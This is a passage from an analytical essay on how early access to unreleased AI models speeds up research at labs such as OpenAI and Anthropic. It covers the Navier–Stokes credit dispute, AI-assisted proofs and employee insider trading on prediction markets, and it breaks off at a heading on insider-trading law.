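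An acceleration could have other causes, such as more staff, better management or more computing power. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The employees it interviewed disagreed, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

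Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combine the two estimates and conclude that AI by itself makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI added about 0.7. The same calculation with METR's lower figure of 1.4 gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.3. These forecasters, who study how soon AI could automate AI research, had considered a speed-up as large as 1.7 very unlikely for November 2026, with a probability below 4% even in their most aggressive model. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

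Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. A model's capability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of progress. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

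Ten is close to the twelve in the Slack polls, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good.

The polls and the benchmark trend are compatible, but the match between Cotra's figure and the polls is only weak evidence for either, because Cotra's answer depends heavily on the starting figure. Starting from METR's 1.4 instead of 2, and counting algorithms as half of past progress, the same method gives a labour speed-up of only about three, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

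### How much comes from the models being unreleased?

Nearly all of these measures mix released and unreleased models. OpenAI's totals for agent time and spending do not separate the models it sells from those it keeps internal, and staff do much of the work through Codex, which customers can also use. Anthropic's chart of code per engineer cannot isolate the effect of Mythos Preview. It marks both the date when staff got the model and the date when the company announced it, but these are only six weeks apart and the chart counts by quarter. Engineers also kept using other models.

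METR dates the faster trend from October 2025, four months before staff could use Mythos Preview, so that model can't have started the acceleration, although it may have sustained it. dprkay redrew METR's chart and suggests that the data fit a large jump when Mythos Preview arrived, followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before. On this view, the jump accounts for some of the apparent acceleration, and staff use of the model explains only part of the steeper trend that followed. Training a model takes time, so any help staff got from Mythos Preview in March would have shown up in benchmark scores only later.

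A few figures do concern a particular unreleased model. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This test is more objective than a survey, but the two models are eleven months apart, and customers had received several models better than Opus 4 in the meantime. It would be fairer to compare Mythos Preview with the best model on sale in April 2026.

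The surveys come closer to comparing unreleased models with public ones. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Opus 4.6, which was public by March 2026, raised their output to 2.5 times its normal level. Their estimate for Mythos Preview, which was still unreleased that month, was four times. If both estimates are right, the unreleased model made staff 1.6 times as productive as the public one would have. However, the questions and respondents differed between the surveys, and the capability gap between unreleased and public models was unusually wide that month.

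A comparison over a longer period gives a lower figure. The speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported rose eightfold, from 1.5 to 12 times, in the fourteen months to October 2026. If it grew at a steady rate, it increased by a factor of about 1.35 every two months, and staff have been roughly two months ahead of the public on average. An employee with the best internal model would then work about a third faster than the same employee with the best public model and the same budget. If staff exaggerated more as the models improved, the true difference is smaller.

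The effect on research would be smaller still. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, making labour 1.35 times as fast makes algorithms improve about 1.16 times as fast. So a two-month head start might add about 15% to the pace at which algorithms improve, and less to the pace at which models improve overall. This is a rough estimate based on opinion polls, but it suggests that most of the acceleration comes from having very good AI and plenty of it, and only a modest part from having it before everyone else.

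Even a modest advantage can grow, because each improved model helps staff build the next. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access and large budgets for running models could reinforce each other in this way. Companies without frontier models of their own are the most likely to fall behind. OpenAI and Anthropic each have internal models, so early access gives neither much of a lead over the other unless its model is clearly better.

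The most direct claim about a single model came from Thibault Sottiaux, who has led OpenAI's work on Codex. In September 2026 he said that Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, had moved some of the company's plans forward by six months. Unlike the totals for agent time, his claim is about time saved by one model, which OpenAI's staff could use before its customers.

This is still weak evidence. Sottiaux did not say how long the plans were originally meant to take, and the size of the speed-up depends on that. Finishing six months early means working twice as fast on a one-year plan but only 1.2 times as fast on a three-year plan. Sottiaux also referred only to "some" plans, which may be the ones that benefited most. A plan can also move to an earlier date without anybody working faster, for instance if OpenAI had scheduled a product for when a sufficiently capable model existed and Astra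 was that model.

OpenAI had also had little time in which to save six months. From August 7, it allowed Astra to run only in higher-security research environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Sottiaux's figure therefore probably reflects expected savings more than time already saved. OpenAI already scores its agents on the tasks researchers give them, so it could check the claim by comparing Astra on those tasks with the best model then on sale, at the same cost.

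## Do company researchers reach scientific results first?

Scientific discoveries are easier to date than product plans because they have publication dates and named authors. Outsiders can see who finished first even if they know little about the model that helped. Finishing first also matters more in science than in most work. A two-month head start may speed up a company's algorithmic progress by only about 15%, but a mathematician who completes a proof even two days after a rival usually gets far less of the credit.

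### Results from inside the companies

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He used the unreleased "research" version of Claude that Mills described. In his announcement, he says he discovered the proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). He guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

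An Anthropic employee had already asked Claude to work on the hypothesis in August. The model failed, but it found a related result that Anthropic calls an unintended byproduct, which Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined. Anthropic tried again in November with the model that succeeded. Number theorists at a university could have put the same question to a public model, but they did not have access to that one.

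OpenAI's October 6 release involved much less human direction. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted 722 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of results. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about one problem in eleven. OpenAI supplied the problems and its model wrote the manuscripts, so the credit goes mainly to the company.

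An internal Anthropic model took less than half an hour to solve a puzzle about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the traffic on the internet. Widely used American standards for this cryptography depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the agency break the encryption. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that the model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase.

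Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer outside Anthropic, had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier. He reproduced the result and declared the matter closed in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Although the bounty was open to anyone, only Anthropic could use that model.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. One version of the problem allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. The Euler equations cover the simpler case of a fluid without friction.

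Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, developed the approach that led to the answer. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was too rough for the Clay problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams in the later dispute relied heavily on this work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

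One of those teams was Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They worked for about a year with several AI tools, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. By August 22, 2026, they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster says that the project was a personal collaboration involving neither man's employer, and that he paid for his group's tools from his own research funds.

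The other team was at OpenAI, which describes the work in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company had been training a new model since August 28. On September 1 its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, so they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started.

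The two sides spoke on September 6. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results late the next day, and OpenAI announced its own about twelve hours later. OpenAI recognises that the pair were first to the result on the Euler equations with a smooth force, but credits its own system with the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

The sides disagree about how much people contributed to OpenAI's proof. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who handled the talks, told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says this was untrue, because a whole team had worked on the problem and had started the model on easier problems. OpenAI's published account supports much of Buckmaster's description. But Bubeck also says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying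 to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Both statements can be true if staff managed the agents without supplying any mathematics.

Buckmaster and Bubeck also disagree about authorship. Buckmaster says he declined two proposals from OpenAI. Under the first, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result, and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledging OpenAI's model. He says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck replies that he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's. Both men may be describing the second proposal, since Buckmaster also says it was for a paper on OpenAI's proof.

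Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his own career, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for what he called an "extremely poor choice of words". He says he made the remark after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he withdrew it at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his staff had acted with integrity throughout. No independent body has examined either account.

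The most serious question is whether the pair's unpublished work helped OpenAI's model. They had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a later, stronger statement from the company that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough but not most of the year the pair spent preparing for it.

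Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof used a smooth outside force, an approach that almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing. At a press briefing, Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method from the pair's, but Scientific American notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution did follow a similar method. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the basic method, OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and staff had told separate groups of agents to try every version of the problem, including those with a force. The agents' logs would be better evidence than the proof. Buckmaster says that he does not know whether OpenAI used the pair's data and that he is accusing nobody.

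Even if no data passed between the teams, the pair's progress affected OpenAI's choice of problem. Altman confirmed that the company tried the Clay problems because of rumours about Anthropic's models. A rumour that somebody has solved a problem suggests that it can now be solved, and a company with thousands of agents can act on the rumour within hours.

Bubeck adds that the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof. Buckmaster lists Claude among his tools but does not give a version. If Bubeck is right, both teams had help from unreleased models, and Buckmaster benefited from one because he happened to be working with an Anthropic employee.

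### When outsiders share in the benefit

Other outsiders have benefited through more formal routes. On October 5, university computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The first problem is to determine whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the second is to find the shortest route between every two of n points in a network. Many results in computer science depended on the assumptions that the number of steps required must grow about as fast as n² for the first and n³ for the second. The paper refutes both assumptions by reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. They are the paper's authors, so much of the professional advantage went to people outside the company.

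Physical Superintelligence, an outside startup, had more control. Its research system ran a non-public Anthropic model and found a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem means that, for certain yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer cannot handle most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup directed the work and received the credit, although Anthropic still decided who could use the model.

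| Result | Who had the unreleased model | Who directed the work | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, at Anthropic | Alpöge, with Claude ahead of him by the end | Alpöge and Claude |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | OpenAI, mostly with one prompt per problem | OpenAI and its model |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI | OpenAI staff, who steered groups of agents | OpenAI's system, building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa |
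| Euler with a smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, according to Bubeck | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Buckmaster and Alpöge, building on the same work |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and Claude |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Anthropic | Alman and Vassilevska Williams, for the refinement | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Physical Superintelligence, through Anthropic | Physical Superintelligence | Physical Superintelligence |

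Public models have also produced major results. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* points out that Anthropic had released the model to the public a few weeks earlier. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took an hour to prove the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old problem, and The Algorithmic Bridge stresses that this model was also public. An outsider could have found either result, but an Anthropic employee found the first, which suggests that company researchers benefit from their knowledge of the models as well as from early access.

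### Checking a proof and repeating a discovery

Nobody needs an unreleased model to check these results. Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, ran his own computer checks, which confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines. As Quanta Magazine explains, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians meant to prove. The elliptic-curve answer is even easier to check, because anyone can start the generator at the right time and compare its output with the published seeds.

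Checking a manuscript takes much more work without a formal version, which a computer can check. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts over a sign error and had formalised the main results of 300 of the remaining 719. That leaves 419 for people to check or formalise. By October 8, OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen. AI can reduce this work as well as add to it. In September, Anthropic used Claude to formalise the 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026).

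Repeating a discovery requires the model, the prompts and enough computing power. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens on everything the company tried, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. Bubeck estimated several million dollars. An outsider with an equally good model would therefore have had to spend several times the value of the prize.

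The October manuscripts cost far less to produce. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the average manuscript at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service that individuals can buy. The main obstacle to repeating such results is lack of access to the model, and that obstacle should disappear once the public can use one as good.

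Repeating a model's work adds little confidence in a theorem that a computer has already checked. It matters more for claims about how the model found the proof, such as how often it fails, how much help it needs and whether the key idea was in its training data. A correct proof is compatible with almost any answer to those questions. This is why the dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes result continued even though Lean settled the mathematics in 17 hours.

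### Priority, careers and the choice of problems

Competing to be first also affects how people publish. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making their proofs readable, but hurried once word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for the rushed papers and called one of them "AI slop". He had wanted readers to see a mathematical argument first, with a computer's certificate only accompanying it. The pair still made their work easy to check. The Next Web notes that they published Lean files anyone could run, whereas OpenAI first described its result on a press call, before releasing a proof.

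Researchers have more reason to keep their work secret when a rumour about it can attract a competitor with 10,000 agents. Mathematicians normally discuss unfinished work at seminars and in letters, and many now also discuss it with AI tools. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies the central question as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' products for unpublished discoveries. Researchers who decide they cannot will have to use weaker tools and will fall further behind the companies' own staff.

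Prizes matter less than careers in these cases. The Clay prize is a small sum for OpenAI, which gained more from the publicity. On the day of the announcement, its finance chief cited the Navier–Stokes result in an essay on the company's business prospects (Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026)). A young mathematician may need one good result to get a permanent job. If a company solves a student's thesis problem halfway through the doctorate, the student loses the result and perhaps the job.

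Early access therefore changes which problems are worth choosing, but the incentives it creates are not a good guide to which problems matter most. Companies have a reason to prefer famous problems, because outsiders recognise them. An earlier internal OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In a comment that OpenAI published, the mathematician Noga Alon said that everybody in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Academics have a reason to avoid such problems. A student who needs three years for a thesis is safer with a question that no company is likely to put to its next model, or one whose answer a computer cannot easily check.

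Buckmaster himself thinks the dispute matters less than what the model helped achieve. A mathematician and a model had done in a month what he expected to take years, and he compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. On this view, public models will change how universities train students and assign credit, whatever happens to unreleased ones. That seems right over several years, but it doesn't help a researcher whose rival has a better model now.

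### What OpenAI offers academics

OpenAI changed its approach after mathematicians criticised its October 6 release. Signal Desk, drawing on a report by The Verge, says more than three dozen of them called it overwhelming, surreal or unprecedented. The company had chosen when to publish, but other people had to do much of the checking. Researchers also objected that the model was closed, TechSpot reported. Even the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release the "beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

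In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on October 26, OpenAI described such manuscripts as "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. It announced three new results, in harmonic analysis, the theory of computation and quantum physics, and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to study them. The shepherds recommended a different release strategy for each field.

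This answers part of the criticism. Specialists can prepare for a result before it is made public, and those who explain it well may earn some credit. But a specialist who shepherds a result starts work after the company's model has finished. One of the new results settled, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and those who hoped to move on to higher dimensions lost the chance to be first, however carefully OpenAI handled the announcement.

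In July, OpenAI also began giving academics free access to its products, arguing that the benefits of frontier AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies" (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026)). Demand was high enough that OpenAI chose the first 10,000 participants by lottery. In November it expanded the programme to up to 200,000 researchers and promised in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it would not, by default, train its models on data they share through the programme, which addresses the worry about unpublished drafts. The grants are for ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary subscription, so they reduce the cost of using public models but do not shorten the lag.

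## Have employees used early access for private gain?

The head start that helps company researchers find new theorems could also help them make money outside their jobs. Before a model's release, an employee knows things about it that outsiders don't, such as its launch date or test scores. The employee can also use the model itself, for instance to analyse a company's accounts, write software or look for security flaws. These advantages are separate, since an employee could bet on the launch date without ever using the model, or have the model write trading software without knowing when it will launch.

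OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets, and US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer over bets on search data. As far as public accounts show, neither case involved an employee using an unreleased model.

### Bets on a company's plans

A prediction market contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price is roughly the probability that traders give the event. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reported that a dollar bet on Anthropic going public by the end of 2026 would, at the time of writing, win 71 cents. This implies a price of about 58 cents per contract, or a 58% chance. According to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, the company's shares began trading on November 19. Anyone who had known the company's schedule could have bought the contract at little risk.

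In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee after investigating their activity on Polymarket and other prediction markets. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff in a message that the employee used confidential company information in connection with these markets. Wired called it the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing somebody over such trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of the Wired report.

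OpenAI's dismissal of an employee is good evidence that at least one employee misused inside knowledge, because a company has little reason to invent a breach by its own staff. But OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. The information may have been a model's launch date or something unrelated to any model.

### Suspicious trades and what they prove

Wired also reported an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, of Polymarket bets on events at OpenAI since March 2023. Polymarket runs on a public blockchain, where anybody can see what a wallet (an account) bought and when, but not who owns it. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on factors including each wallet's age, trading history and bet size. Many of the positions depended on when OpenAI would release products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

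In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, or about $23,800 each. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used another new wallet to bet that he would return. The wallet made more than $16,000 and was never used for another bet.

These patterns justify an investigation, but they don't show that the traders were insiders. Luck alone produces some suspicious accounts. Suppose 1,000 new wallets each make one large bet with a one-in-ten chance of winning. About 100 will win without inside information, and each will be a new account with one bold, correct prediction. To judge the winners fairly, an analyst also has to count the similar wallets that lost.

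A cluster is harder to explain by luck, which is why Matt Saincome, Unusual Whales' chief executive, called the clustering "the tell". But one person could have opened all 13 wallets, or a rumour could have led several strangers to make the same bet. An owner with inside knowledge might also be a supplier, a journalist or an employee's friend rather than an employee. The bet on Altman has a more ordinary explanation, since the press was already reporting talks about his return.

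In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025). If the accounts' owners worked at OpenAI, they profited from knowledge of an unreleased model, but the trading records cannot show where they worked.

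### The Google case

Investigators can sometimes identify the person behind a suspicious account. In December 2025, a Polymarket user drew public attention by making more than $1 million on bets about Google's Year in Search, an annual list of popular searches. Edelstein (2026) recalls that people asked at the time whether the user was a Google insider. Prosecutors gave their answer nearly six months later.

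Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering on May 27, 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he looked up unpublished data in an internal tool with a banner that included the words "Google Confidential" in red, then traded on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. Between October 15 and December 4, 2025, the account risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million, a return of roughly 44%.

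*Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes an early bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the year's top trending person. When internal figures showed the singer D4vd in the lead, the trader allegedly placed new bets. At one point the market gave D4vd almost no chance (Fortune, 2026), so a correct bet would have paid many times the stake. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, filed a civil complaint the same day as the prosecutors' charges. The complaint alleges "near-perfect accuracy" on at least 23 contracts, according to the commission's announcement on Mondo Visione.

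In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that American commodities law does not cover the bets and that the data had no commercial value to Google. They did not outright deny that their client made money from internal information, according to the Wired report in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

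The alleged scheme used company data, not a model, but it is relevant because Google shared the data so widely. Google said the tool was available to all employees, so nobody needed a senior position or special permission to see the figures. Most Anthropic employees also have access to its unreleased models. Information that thousands of people can see is harder to protect than information only a few executives have, and its misuse is harder to trace to one person.

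The case also shows that identifying a trader can take a lot of evidence. Prosecutors linked the trades to Spagnuolo's access to Google's data, the FBI traced the account's cryptocurrency payments, and Polymarket says it worked closely with the authorities. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, solved a smaller case itself. It found that a user who had traded about $4,000 on markets about the YouTube creator MrBeast, with "near-perfect" success, was a video editor at the creator's company. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Kalshi fined the editor $20,000 and suspended the account for two years, and that the company then fired the editor.

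| Case | Information the trader had or may have had | Money involved | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissal | Confidential OpenAI information of an undisclosed kind | Undisclosed | OpenAI's own investigation |
| 13 wallets before the browser launch | Possibly the launch date | $309,486 staked | Unusual Whales' analysis of trading patterns |
| Four accounts before GPT-5.2 | Possibly the release date | Over $13,000 in profit | Trading records that The Information examined |
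| Google engineer | Unpublished search data | About $1.2 million in profit | Criminal and civil complaints, which the defence disputes |
| MrBeast editor | Probably unpublished details of videos | About $4,000 traded | Kalshi's investigation |

Prediction markets have not always wanted to keep insiders out. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The argument has some merit, because if an insider's bet raises the price of a contract on a March launch, everybody watching the market learns that a March launch is likely. But the insider's profit comes from other traders, who did not know whom they were betting against, and only the employer had the right to disclose the information. Polymarket has since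 rewritten its rules to explicitly bar users from trading on contracts where they might hold confidential information.

### Making money with the model itself

The reports of these cases do not describe any employee using an unreleased model to choose investments, collect a bug bounty, win a contest, build a side project or start a company. This is weak evidence that no one has done so, because the reports were about leaked information and their writers had no particular reason to look for misuse of a model.

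The Euler proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge is a partial parallel. If it was a personal project, as Buckmaster says, and the pair used internal Anthropic models, as Bubeck says, then an Anthropic employee used an unreleased model outside the job. But the pair gained authorship, and a company may be happy for its staff to do mathematics this way. Anthropic's answer to the elliptic-curve puzzle shows that an internal model can solve a problem with a bounty on it, but the company itself announced that result.

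Trading on a model's forecasts is usually less profitable than trading on secret information. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. An employee who knows that it will happen makes 80 cents per contract. An employee whose model correctly puts the chance at 25% makes an average of 5 cents per contract and loses three times out of four. That employee would need about 300 independent bets of this kind before the expected profit was twice the typical swing from luck. The employee also competes with investment firms, which can run public models on large budgets. These disadvantages may partly explain why the known cases involve secret information.

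Bug bounties are more promising. Software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, usually rewarding only the first person to report each one. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding such flaws, six weeks before partner organisations did. In principle, an employee could have spent March 2026 collecting bounties that few outsiders could have won. Contests with cash prizes create a similar opportunity when using a better model can be enough to win.

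A new company would benefit less. An employee might use an unreleased model to build a prototype and then resign to sell it, but competitors would have a comparable model after about two months on average, which is a short time for a business. The advantage would last longer if the developer never released the model, or if the employee had used it to make a discovery that others could not easily repeat.

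### Why outsiders would struggle to see it

A bet on a launch date can look suspicious because it comes shortly before an event that insiders knew about. A share purchase based on a model's analysis need not come before any company announcement. The broker sees an ordinary order, and the reasoning behind it may use only public information. A bug report describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, but need not name the model that found it. Finished software looks much the same whichever model helped write it. Public models can also do all of this work, so even clear signs of AI assistance would not show that someone had used an unreleased model.

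The developer can record what staff ask its models, but it cannot see their brokerage accounts. A private request may also look like ordinary work, because employees test new models on finance, security and competition problems as part of their jobs. At the public price of Claude Fable 5.2, it costs $1.60 to have a model read 100,000 tokens of company reports and write 20,000 tokens of analysis. The median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day in November, about 1,500 times as much, so a review of spending would not reveal such a request.

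To connect a model's answer to a profit, an investigator would need records from both the developer and a broker, an exchange or a bounty programme. In the Google case, prosecutors could match access to internal data with trades and payments, but they started with an account whose winnings were conspicuous. An employee who made modest profits in an ordinary brokerage account would give them no such lead.

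Even when a company catches somebody, the public may not hear about it. Simo told employees about the OpenAI dismissal, and outsiders learned of it because Wired reported the message. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The same is probably true of most staff misuse, unless it leads to criminal charges or a journalist finds out.

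### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI told Wired that its rules bar staff from exploiting the company's secrets "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". This covers a bet on a launch date. It also covers an employee who learns that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking and bets against a security company's shares, because the model's ability is confidential.

The rule is harder to apply when an employee uses the model itself. Suppose an employee gives an unreleased model the published accounts of a shipping company, asks whether the shares are cheap, and buys some. The accounts are public, and the employee has revealed nothing about OpenAI. One could argue that the model's answer is confidential OpenAI information because it came from a confidential system, or that it is just an opinion about a shipping company. A rule against personal use of unreleased models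 would cover this case whether or not the answer is confidential information.

Google's position in the Spagnuolo case also rests on confidentiality. Prosecutors say Spagnuolo had certified an understanding of several Google confidentiality and ethics policies. Google called using the data for bets "a serious breach of our policies" and placed the engineer on leave. Written policies give an employer grounds to act, but neither they nor the banner on the tool prevented the alleged trades.

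Anthropic has considered a stricter control on sales of its own shares. Reuters reported on July 23, 2026, citing The Information, that the company might require all employees to sell through preset trading plans once it was public. These are known as 10b5-1 plans, after a rule of the US securities regulator, and companies typically use them only for top executives and some finance and legal staff. An employee who arranged in January to sell 100 shares on the first of every month could not simply time a sale around a later model snapshot that turned out much better or worse than expected.

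This would suit an AI company better than the usual arrangement. Public companies typically let most employees trade during windows tied to earnings reports, as Intelligize explains. That works well when the main secret is the quarter's results, because the report reveals them. But a snapshot can reach most of a developer's staff at any time, and may still be secret when the next window opens. The problem became more pressing for Anthropic in November, because its employees now know things about unreleased models that could move the price of a stock on Nasdaq. Before the listing, there had been no public market for its shares, according to its registration document, *Form S-1* (2026).

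Preset plans control when employees sell Anthropic's shares, but employees could still use early access to profit from prediction markets, another company's stock or bug bounties. Some companies have extended their rules to prediction markets. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, said in April that its insider-trading policy covers them, according to Intelligize. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises companies to check whether their confidentiality and personal trading policies do the same.

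Side projects raise a question of ownership as well as secrecy. Technology companies' employment contracts commonly give the employer rights to what staff invent. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, protects inventions that employees make entirely on their own time and without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless they relate to the employer's business. That protection would probably not cover a product that an employee built with an unreleased model on company computers. The company could then claim the product if the contract allowed it, but it would first have to find out how the employee had made it.

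## Would insider-trading law apply?

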